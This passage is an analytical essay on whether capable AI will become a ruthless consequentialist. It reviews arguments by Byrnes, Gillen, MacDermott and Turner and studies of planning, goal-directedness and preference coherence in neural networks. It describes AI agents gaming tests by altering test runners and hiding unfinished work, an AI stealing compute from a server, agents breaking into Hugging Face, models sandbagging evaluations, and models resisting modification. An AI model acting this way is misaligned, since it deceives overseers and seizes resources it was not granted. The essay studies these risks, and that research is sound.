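Gillen grants that such an AI wouldn't look for loopholes, but says the example assumes developers have already solved the hard part. Nobody knows how to build preferences that stay intact while an AI becomes more intelligent and discovers new options. Greenblatt thinks tests would help. Unless the AI is deceiving them, developers can try again after bad results, and good results mean they have probably got roughly the qualities they wanted. He still sees a substantial chance of catastrophe. Both think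 an AI with mixed preferences could be stable, but they disagree about how precisely developers would have to instil those preferences.

Gillen also accuses Byrnes of attacking a position that Yudkowsky doesn't hold. He says none of the posts Byrnes cites claims that AIs can care only about the distant future, and that nobody he knows believes this even of rational people, who spend money at theme parks, for example. Gillen regards pure consequentialism as a simplification that works well when value adds up over time, because the future then matters much more than the present. Another commenter says that the utility functions Yudkowsky has in mind cover whole histories. Byrnes remained unconvinced, but added the note acknowledging that he may have misread Yudkowsky.

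If the commenters are right, Byrnes must show more than that mixed preferences are possible, because Yudkowsky could agree that they are. The second commenter does agree, and asks Byrnes to write such preferences down as a utility function over histories. The commenter expects the function to be so complicated that training would be unlikely to find it. Byrnes accepts that he has no worked-out proposal.

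The same commenter warns against giving an AI different goals in different situations. Suppose an AI maximises profit on weekdays and follows its owner's wishes at weekends. On Friday it has a reason to rewrite its code to keep maximising profit on Saturday. The problem is real, but it arises only if Friday's goal covers Saturday's profits. An AI whose only goal was to do each day's work well would have no reason to rewrite its code in this way.

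### What training selects for

Byrnes takes the argument from training more seriously. Suppose a coding agent trains on 1,000 tasks, 20 of which have incorrect tests. An agent that aims to write working software will fail those 20, while one that aims to pass tests can pass all 1,000. Training favours the higher-scoring agent, so as training methods improve, developers should get something closer to a pure consequentialist that pursues reward.

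In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes the inference that selecting for reward produces an agent that wants reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot is processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens its habits of finding trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, since training never strengthened any thoughts about it.

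Like Yudkowsky, Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without making it people's goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that like red things. In the coding example, correcting the 20 faulty tests would remove the advantage of aiming at test results.

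Some theorems guarantee that RL ends with a policy that gets the most reward possible, but Turner replies that they assume conditions real agents don't meet, such as exploring everything. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Similarly, people can avoid addiction to a drug by never trying it, however rewarding it would have been.

This is a good objection to the claim that trained agents will want reward, but it does little to show that they won't be consequentialists. Turner's robot tries to bring about a future without trash. He expects an intelligent version to refuse to press the button, because it would foresee that pressing it would give it other goals and leave trash on the floor. That robot chooses actions for their predicted outcomes, and the outcome it cares about is one that accompanied reward in training.

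Turner also acknowledged a limit to the objection in 2023, when he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan with a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that agents optimise for reward under a broad range of RL algorithms. Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI to use a model-based method, in which the agent compares plans by their predicted value. Even this agent would pursue its learned estimate of reward, which can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried.

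Turner also allows that training on many kinds of task might strengthen thoughts about reward. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets practises each skill only part of the time, whereas thinking about how to score well could help with both. He had not yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a language model, which has already learned a lot about tests and scoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days thinking about a scorer, so such thoughts can become important. This doesn't tell us whether the agents wanted reward for its own sake.

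Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on the reward function. RL usually uses what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend on what an AI visibly does and not on what it is thinking. An AI that avoids doing bad things therefore gets the same reward as one that avoids getting caught. Byrnes thinks the human brain produces compassion with a reward that does depend on thoughts, and he is trying to work out how to build something similar. If he is right, the argument from training applies to the usual methods but not to every possible one.

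### Only two explanations

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) presents Byrnes's own case for expecting consequentialist AI as a dialogue with a fictional optimist. The optimist says that hardly any known minds, human or artificial, are ruthless, so it would be strange to expect ruthlessness from superintelligence. Byrnes answers that an AI able to run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, isn't a randomly chosen mind. Random actions would practically never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds actions that do.

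He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The first is consequentialism, in which an AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The second is imitative learning, in which an AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does that. An imitator isn't ruthless by default because most of the people it imitates aren't.

A language model that learns to predict the next word in a text can imitate people simply by outputting its predictions, without wanting to copy anybody. This differs from human imitation, because people copy others when they want to. They may take up skateboarding after seeing someone they admire do it, but seeing someone they despise do it may put them off.

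Byrnes's claim that there are only two explanations is hard to assess because "consequentialism" can be defined broadly or narrowly. Spiders' webs and a Pong system's paddle movements can be effective without planning or imitation of people, and Ruoss and colleagues' chess network imitated a non-human planner. In each case, evolution, RL or the chess engine's search selected for good results. If consequentialism includes all of these, Byrnes's list may be complete. But Byrnes's conclusion about ruthlessness requires a consequentialist as defined earlier, which must still search for good outcomes when it acts.

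### How much ability comes from imitation

Byrnes claims that when a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would do the same in similar circumstances. In *Foom & Doom 2* he supports this with guesses about how often a model would find a difficult mathematical proof at each stage of training. Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to predict human text. The last column of the table converts his guesses into bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance of success.

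| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting network | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | none |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RL on human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL on answers a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

By these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95% of the bits, so even his own guesses fall a little short of 99%. He also argues that RL changes the network much less than pretraining does. RL on ratings uses far less computing power than pretraining and often adds a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. RL on checkable answers uses more, but as Byrnes understands it, most of that power goes into generating attempts, and the training makes relatively few changes to the network.

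Measuring RL's contribution in bits can understate its importance. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a random network gets each step right one time in 100,000. Pretraining raises this to 90%, and RL raises it to 99%. RL then supplies less than 1% of the bits, as Byrnes says, but it raises the chance of completing all 100 steps from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three.

A few bits can also change a model's behaviour. If a pretrained model cheats in 1% of its attempts, RL needs to supply fewer than seven bits to make it cheat every time. Byrnes describes this kind of training as favouring some patterns learned in pretraining over others, and the favoured patterns may include dangerous ones.

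Byrnes makes a similar point about decent behaviour. To illustrate his account with made-up numbers, suppose that after pretraining 60% of a model's behaviour is reliably decent, 6% is decent only until the model can gain by betraying someone, and 34% is rude or incoherent. Human raters mark down the rude and incoherent behaviour, but they can't tell lasting decency from the temporary kind. After training on their ratings, about 91% of the model's behaviour is reliably decent and 9% is temporarily so, the same ten-to-one ratio as before. RL on checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds. Byrnes expects this to worsen the ratio, partly because of his general argument about RL and partly because heavy users report that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. He thinks better training tasks would reduce the damage, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

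In February 2026, Byrnes repeated his claim that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, and a commenter objected that RL makes up a growing part of training. The RL papers Byrnes cites for his claim date from 2025, so they may not describe newer models. He had already said that his estimate might stop being true if RL grew enough, and that people should then worry more about language models scheming. OpenAI has since traced part of the cheating behind the Hugging Face incident to shortcuts that its training rewarded. That is the kind of change Byrnes was worried about, but it doesn't show how much of the models' ability came from RL.

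### Going beyond the training data

Byrnes thinks the long-term danger is much the same whether or not the estimate stays true. If language models keep getting their abilities from imitation, he expects them never to get far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will have to come from another kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. If someone does get language models that far, he thinks they will do it by making the models consequentialists. In both cases, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless by default.

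This argument depends mainly on the claim that imitation can't go far beyond its data. In the comments, Byrnes supports the claim by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they would make the kind of progress humanity has made since the Stone Age. The models would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up until the system failed. Byrnes concludes that something must select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

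A commenter replies that a perfect imitation of people would also invent writing and science, because people did. Byrnes answers that language models imitate people at a given moment but not how those people learn. A model might imitate Joe today and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not how he changes over that month, at least not well enough to learn a subject missing from its data. The commenter points out that this would make the models bad imitators, which is a different complaint from imitation being too weak.

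The commenter also suggests that people who could remember only the last hour might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes. They would select ideas by results but wouldn't be ruthless, because they would still have human social instincts. A language model that had picked up something like those instincts from human text might be able to do the same. This seems to be a gap in Byrnes's argument, because a scientist can select beliefs by experiment without being willing to do anything for a result. But the commenter suspects that, although developers could probably build such a system from language models and RL, in practice they would make it ruthless by accident.

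### The six-month research project

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, MacDermott considers the same question on a smaller scale. His example is an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning project but sees no reason to break into a server for more computing power. Gillen thinks such an AI is possible but unlikely. In his account of the break-in, the AI realises it needs more computing power, looks for sources and finds processors on a server. It then tries to get access by searching for passwords, asking or tricking people, or exploiting a program it is allowed to run. If all of that fails, it looks elsewhere or finds a way to manage without.

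Gillen says that an AI stealing processors would be doing ordinary problem-solving. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, work out where to find it and get it. An AI that practises this on thousands of varied problems can't rely on memorised solutions, so it learns a general pattern that works whatever is missing. He claims that any truly original project would include more than ten steps that differ more from the AI's training than the theft does. An AI that can generalise far enough to carry out those steps should also be able to think of taking the processors.

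MacDermott thinks existing networks become more capable largely by storing more useful habits and evaluations, which can add up to competent planning in one area without producing a general planner that uses everything the system knows. For example, a language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although it is the same fact. Such a model would find it easier to trick Cruise into thinking it knows his mother than to trick her into thinking it knows her son. The knowledge it can use in a plan therefore depends on how it encounters the situation.

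Gillen accepts that some facts are harder to recall, but he says the habit of looking for what is missing doesn't depend on any particular fact. An AI that can't remember something can still think of related things or consider where the answer might be.

MacDermott and Gillen make the most progress when they discuss a thought experiment in which developers reward an AI both for good research and for ideas that resemble one particular scientist's. MacDermott expects this to change which ideas the AI considers without giving it a new goal, so it would overlook some strategies that work. Gillen agrees that training can create such blind spots, but he expects the AI to notice and correct them over six months of reading other people's work.

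A commenter proposes letting the AI reconsider its experiments and plans while preventing it from reconsidering its values. Gillen replies that the restriction would have to hold while the AI spent six months on an impossible problem, even though it was getting in the way of a solution.

Gillen's argument is more convincing about what the AI could think of than about what it would do, and MacDermott says he is more interested in what it would do. The pattern of getting whatever is missing includes asking for it, which is one of the steps on Gillen's list. Whether the AI asks or steals depends on whether it minds stealing or expects to get caught, and a general ability to solve problems doesn't determine which it does. But if nothing in its training gave it a reason to prefer asking, it would presumably do whichever seemed more likely to work.

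The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each view. The agents broke in to get information they lacked, much as Gillen would predict. But OpenAI had rewarded a similar intrusion in training, so the break-in may have been a learned habit. The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions and software, as MacDermott would expect.

### Shaped habits and psychological complexity

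Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. Their argument assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way, but Anthropic's researchers have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex". He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out to be wrong. He doesn't dismiss the risk of AI seeking power, but he prefers a more moderate account of it.

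A commenter defending him explains how an AI could understand an incentive without acting on it. A consequentialist programming agent looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is one of them. An agent with what the commenter calls shaped cognition has learned to do the things that produce good code. It might follow the argument for taking over the world and find no flaw in it, yet not feel moved to act. Experts often work this way too, because practice has taught them to see the right move without comparing outcomes.

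The commenter admits that people also plan, and that nobody could have put astronauts on the Moon by habit alone. People rely on habit to decide which options to consider when they plan, and their habits often involve a little planning. He thinks developers may have a good deal of freedom to choose an AI's mixture of planning and habit, but he wouldn't want to risk building a human-level AI based on his argument.

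A critic in the same discussion says it doesn't matter how one particular AI thinks, because even if developers build a powerful AI that doesn't seek power, somebody else can probably build a more powerful one that does, with less effort. This is the argument from competition again, applied to developers, so it also depends on how much ability an AI loses by having scruples. The critic doesn't estimate this loss, but recommends looking at fields with cut-throat competition and few limits on what people can do, since ordinary human life mainly shows how people get by without much planning.

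Amodei is right that an argument about incentives can't establish what a trained model will do. But his evidence comes from models trained so far, and complexity doesn't guarantee safety, since people are psychologically complex and some of them pursue power very effectively.

### What each side would have to concede

Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, contrasts Yudkowsky and Soares with almost everyone who works on language models. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a scheming, ruthless superintelligence because nobody knows how to avoid building one. The language model researchers vary in how worried they are, but those who worry about scheming tend to blame competitive pressure, carelessness or malicious people. Byrnes thinks that anyone who considers superintelligence carefully will find good reasons to expect the worst unless someone makes a technical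 breakthrough. In *Foom & Doom 2*, however, he also says it is implausible that current language models are only pretending to be nice.

To accept both of these views, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to concede that an AI can do a lot of skilled work without being ruthless, and that good behaviour in a model trained mostly by imitation is real evidence about that model. They would then need to say what changes on the way to superintelligence, and when. People who work on language models would have to concede that this evidence weakens as developers train models more for results. They couldn't assume that a much more capable successor would be decent just because today's models are.

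Some evidence suggests that the change may be slow. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer was surprised that the latest version of Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. They discussed, among other things, the "thin layer" of consequentialism that RL adds to a language model. If the layer is still thin, Byrnes can accept the interviewer's observation without changing his forecast, but this also makes the forecast hard to test until the layer gets thicker.

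Greenblatt doubts that a new kind of AI would arrive suddenly. He expects weaker versions first, probably with language models as components, so researchers could study the dangerous features as they appeared. He thinks many current safety methods would carry over. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* also expects useful intermediate systems, but worries about the last step, when developers first combine all the abilities that make an AI dangerous.

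## Evidence on planning and stable goals in AI models

Experiments can partly settle how consequentialist AI models have become, but people often conflate three questions. The first is whether a model plans, meaning that it represents later actions and chooses its next one because of them. The second is whether it applies its abilities to the goal someone gives it. The third is whether it keeps the same goal from one situation to the next. An answer to one question tells us little about the others. For example, a chess engine plans well but has no goals outside the board, and a person can have stable goals but put very little effort into them.

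### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied whether the neural network in Leela Chess Zero considers later moves before choosing one, or only recognises patterns in the current position. They studied the network without the program's usual search. It has 109 million parameters, takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move.

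The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a smaller, weaker version doesn't, since rules of thumb are least likely to work on those. The network has separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly so that the network preferred a different move, then copied one square's activations from the altered position into the network as it processed the original. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, that square's activations held information it needed.

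One important square was where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. Changing the network's activations for that square in the tenth of 15 layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Changing the activations for the most influential of the other squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison excludes the square where the first move lands and the one that differed in the altered position. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read activations, predicted where the later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random settings.

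This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only on puzzles chosen because they probably require it. Jenner and colleagues also followed a single line of play, whereas choosing between plans means comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a lot from position to position.

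*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats these tests on puzzles where the network finds the winning move but plays another, and concludes that the look-ahead still works in those cases.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's developers trained its network to match the results of an earlier version's search, so the network may have learned to look ahead because its training examples came from a system that did. A network trained only on reward is a better test of whether planning can appear without anyone building it in.

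Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a network playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained the agent with model-free RL, which doesn't give it a model of the game to plan with. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them in choosing its actions.

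The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its internal plans became more accurate, as we'd expect if it were using the time to search.

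The researchers then tried to change the plans directly. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar strength.

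| Layer | Agent's route changed | With random patterns | Box's route changed | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The clearest result is for box routes in the third layer, because random patterns almost never worked there. For the agent's own route, results varied enormously between sets of random patterns.

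So RL can produce a planner without anyone writing a planning algorithm. But Sokoban heavily penalizes short-sighted moves, and the network runs its computation three times before each step, which probably makes search easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

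The result also complicates Turner's argument that reward is not what trained agents aim at. He restricted the argument to model-free methods, but the Sokoban agent learned to plan even though it was trained with one. This doesn't show that the agent aims at reward, since its plans are about boxes.

The evidence for internal planning in language models is less tidy. Gemma-2-2B planned ahead on some programming tasks and improvised on others.

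### Effort towards a given goal

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or may not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's score on a task with the score it should get if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

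Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of several blocks, and randomly chosen pairs average 15 cm. One model can measure blocks well enough to build towers of 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weaker model measures so badly that it could average 16 cm at best, which it does, so its goal-directedness is 1 even though its towers are no taller.

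The researchers estimated the full-ability score by testing each part of the task separately. In the tower task, for example, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves this error. The researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made mistakes of the same size while choosing blocks.

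"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, but went ahead with a worse tower.

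The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly general trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability.

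All the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the score measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring may be trading accuracy for speed. A low score could therefore mean that a model has little drive towards any goal, or that it has another goal that the test doesn't measure. A high score can't show that a model cares about outcomes, because a model that simply follows instructions carefully would also get one.

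The method relies on models showing their real abilities when tested on each part separately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a model's goals as models become more capable, partly because some models may deliberately underperform during evaluations. If a model hid its ability to measure blocks, the researchers would underestimate the score it could reach at full ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness.

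### Preferences between outcomes

If a model has stable goals, its choices should be consistent across many comparisons. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, so a model that always answered "A" would count as having no preference.

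The researchers then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because the answers vary, they represented each outcome's utility as a bell curve instead of a single number. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each curve has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The better these curves predict choices that weren't used in the fitting, the more coherent the preferences are.

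More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, as the expected utility theorem requires.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations as means to an end. They described pairs of situations that could each lead to a good or a bad result, with different probabilities. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a situation with a 70% chance of the good result should be worth 0.7. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. So these models seem to value some situations for what they are likely to lead to.

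This is substantial evidence that language models rank outcomes consistently when asked, but weaker evidence that the rankings guide what they do. The researchers tested whether the rankings guide behavior by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. But this test only compares one answer with another, and a model could describe consistent preferences learned from human writing without acting on them.

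Forcing a model to choose also hides preferential gaps, because an even split between two options can mean either indifference or a gap. Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless treat greater confidence as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete.

Their most quotable findings are exchange rates, such as their calculation that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The calculation assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a mild preference can look extreme. Suppose, hypothetically, that saving ten times as many people raises utility by only 0.5. A utility gap of 0.5 between two countries then gives an exchange rate of ten to one, although with the variances in the earlier example the model would choose the favoured country only 69% of the time for equal numbers of lives. The answer also depends on how the question is asked,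 since Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they were more opposed to gaining power by force, and their liking for other kinds of power didn't grow with capability. These are stated preferences, and the researchers say the results don't show that current models resist modification.

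Larger models' discounting of future money also came closer to the hyperbolic curve seen in people. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the long term, but this kind of discounting can make choices inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + t when it is delayed by t months. It would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. If both payments were a year further away, it would value them at about $77 and $107, so it would plan to wait for the larger one. Once the year had passed, it would take the $1,000 instead. A model can therefore rank outcomes more coherently and still be bad at sticking to a plan.

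### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at consistency in what models get wrong. They ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results differ from that average. If a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, its error should come mostly from bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

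Suppose three coding agents each attempt a task with ten tests. We score a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0, and measure error as the average squared distance from 1, as Hägele and colleagues did for software tasks.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes every test 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
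| Passes every test 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The second agent averages 0.8 on each test, 0.2 below 1, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The first two agents fail equally often, but repeating the task helps only with the second. The third makes far fewer mistakes than the others but has the highest error-incoherence, so a high error-incoherence doesn't mean an agent is unreliable.

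Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more random on questions where they reasoned longer and on software tasks where they took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, its answer changed with nearly every attempt. This variation is hard to reconcile with a stable drive for self-preservation, at least in what the model says.

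Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the main result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had more random errors. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but other explanations remain. For example, on some questions a long argument might support a wider range of plausible answers than a short one, whatever model is answering.

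The results for model size are less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence rose with size among small networks trained to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As these networks grew, they improved faster at finding the right target than at moving steadily towards it. Survey respondents also rated more intelligent animals, people, organisations and AI models as less coherent.

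Averaging several answers reduces the random part of an agent's error. With four attempts, the second agent's variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell at the expected rate. Averaging doesn't work for most actions in the world, since an agent usually can't undo them and try again.

### The dispute over incoherence

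Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that how random a model's errors are has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A superintelligence that rarely made mistakes could still be very good at getting what it wanted, even if those mistakes were almost entirely random. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, errors either became more consistent as models got larger or did not change.

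One of the paper's researchers replied in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two were the survey and the small networks imitating a program, while the third, with ready-made language models, gave mixed results. The researcher makes a better case that error-incoherence is linked to task length, since that link appeared throughout the experiments. The team also revised its blog post to make explicit that the measure covers only the share of error due to variance, not how often models err.

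According to the reply, mostly random errors would be reassuring because a model's unwanted goals wouldn't be consistent from one run to the next. This is true if the danger depends on agents pursuing the same goal across many runs. But suppose an agent follows a careful plan to steal money in one run out of a hundred. If theft counts as 1 and honest work as 0, its squared bias is 0.0001 and its variance is 0.0099, the same as for the third coding agent. By this measure, the agent is 99% incoherent, even though it may be perfectly coherent throughout the run in which it steals. Most of OpenAI's agents never joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so joining it might also have counted as mostly random.

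In an earlier reply, the team acknowledged that it hadn't studied whether the errors within a single run fit together. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related argument that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Language models are dynamical systems, in which each step depends on the state left by the previous one, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. The LessWrong post replies that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. The researcher agrees that developers have to work for every useful property. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that it is harder to train a model to be coherent than to train it to have the right goal.

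Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. This is the most important limit on using their results in arguments about proxies. As models improve, they expect random errors and failures to learn the objective to decrease, leaving mistakes in the objective itself as the main source of error. Their results therefore don't suggest that Goodhart failures will become less important. Hägele and colleagues recommend more research on reward hacking.

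### What each side predicted

Planning in Leela and the Sokoban agent fits Yudkowsky's claim that systems good at hard problems search for actions with good results. It also fits MacDermott's account, in which a network becomes a competent planner in one area without using all its knowledge to plan in every area. These findings are evidence against the view that neural networks can only memorise or follow rules of thumb, but they don't settle the dispute between Gillen and MacDermott.

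Evidence on how planning and effort vary is more useful. Gillen expects a capable AI to develop a general habit of noticing what it lacks and getting it. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified its lack of reliable measurements but didn't take more, although it easily could have. This result, the look-ahead that depends on the position, and the intermittent planning in Gemma support MacDermott's view for the systems tested. However, Gillen's prediction is about an AI that can complete a six-month research project, which none of these systems could do.

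Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models choose more consistently, as people who expect pressure towards coherence would predict. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent when models work for longer, which fits the view that intelligent systems tend to be disorganised. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because a model needs only one letter to choose between two short descriptions and may need many actions to complete a software task. The results for longer work are more relevant to the dispute about dangerous agents, which is mostly about long tasks, but Hägele and colleagues measured consistency only between runs.

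Byrnes expects language models to get most of their preferences from people and to become more ruthless as RL supplies more of their ability. The preference data fit the first expectation. Larger models have preferences more similar to each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text, and the way they discount the future is closer to the way people do. Researchers could test the second expectation by giving copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of RL and measuring how often each copy seeks resources or avoids oversight when its task doesn't call for it. None of these studies includes that comparison. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models, which get much more RL, but left them out because the models kept inventing the environment's responses.

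Developers have also replaced most of the language models in these studies. Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, many of Mazeika and colleagues' findings about particular values come from GPT-4o, and Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025. The chess and Sokoban results are less likely to become outdated, because they show that a trained network can plan, and findings about newer models can't disprove that. A trend measured only in models up to 2025 may not continue in agents trained to work for hours.

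## What happens when a capable planner pursues a proxy

A network that has learned to plan can plan towards a flawed objective as easily as a sound one. Most experiments on over-optimised reward models used systems that only write text, whose worst failures are easy to recognise, but a system that chooses actions for their predicted results can fail while appearing to succeed.

### Useless text and skilful mistakes

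In the extreme case, a language model trained for far too long against a reward model drifts into high-scoring nonsense like the text that the TOMPA search finds. A developer who reads a few answers will notice. The failure is also self-limiting, because a model that writes nonsense can't deceive anyone or stop its developers from restoring an earlier version.

Over-optimising a proxy doesn't have to damage a capable planner's abilities, because the planner needs them to pursue its objective. A coding agent that aims only at passing tests can still understand software and write a convincing report. It can alter the program that runs the tests and hand over work that seems finished, and nobody may notice a problem until a customer complains months later. More computing power or wider access would help the agent pass more tests, whether or not the software was any good.

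The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Text can be fluent and wrong long before it turns into nonsense. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) mentions chatbots that tell users what they probably want to hear. This takes no planning, and a flattered user may not notice it. A planner can also fail openly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tasks. But a planner that benefits from hiding its failure may get better at hiding it as it becomes more capable.

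### Pressure from training and pressure from planning

Training and planning both put optimisation pressure on a proxy. A planner compares possible actions and picks the one it expects to score best, and this selection continues after training ends. Early stopping limits what training does to a model, but not how hard the model searches when people use it. The table combines both sources of pressure.

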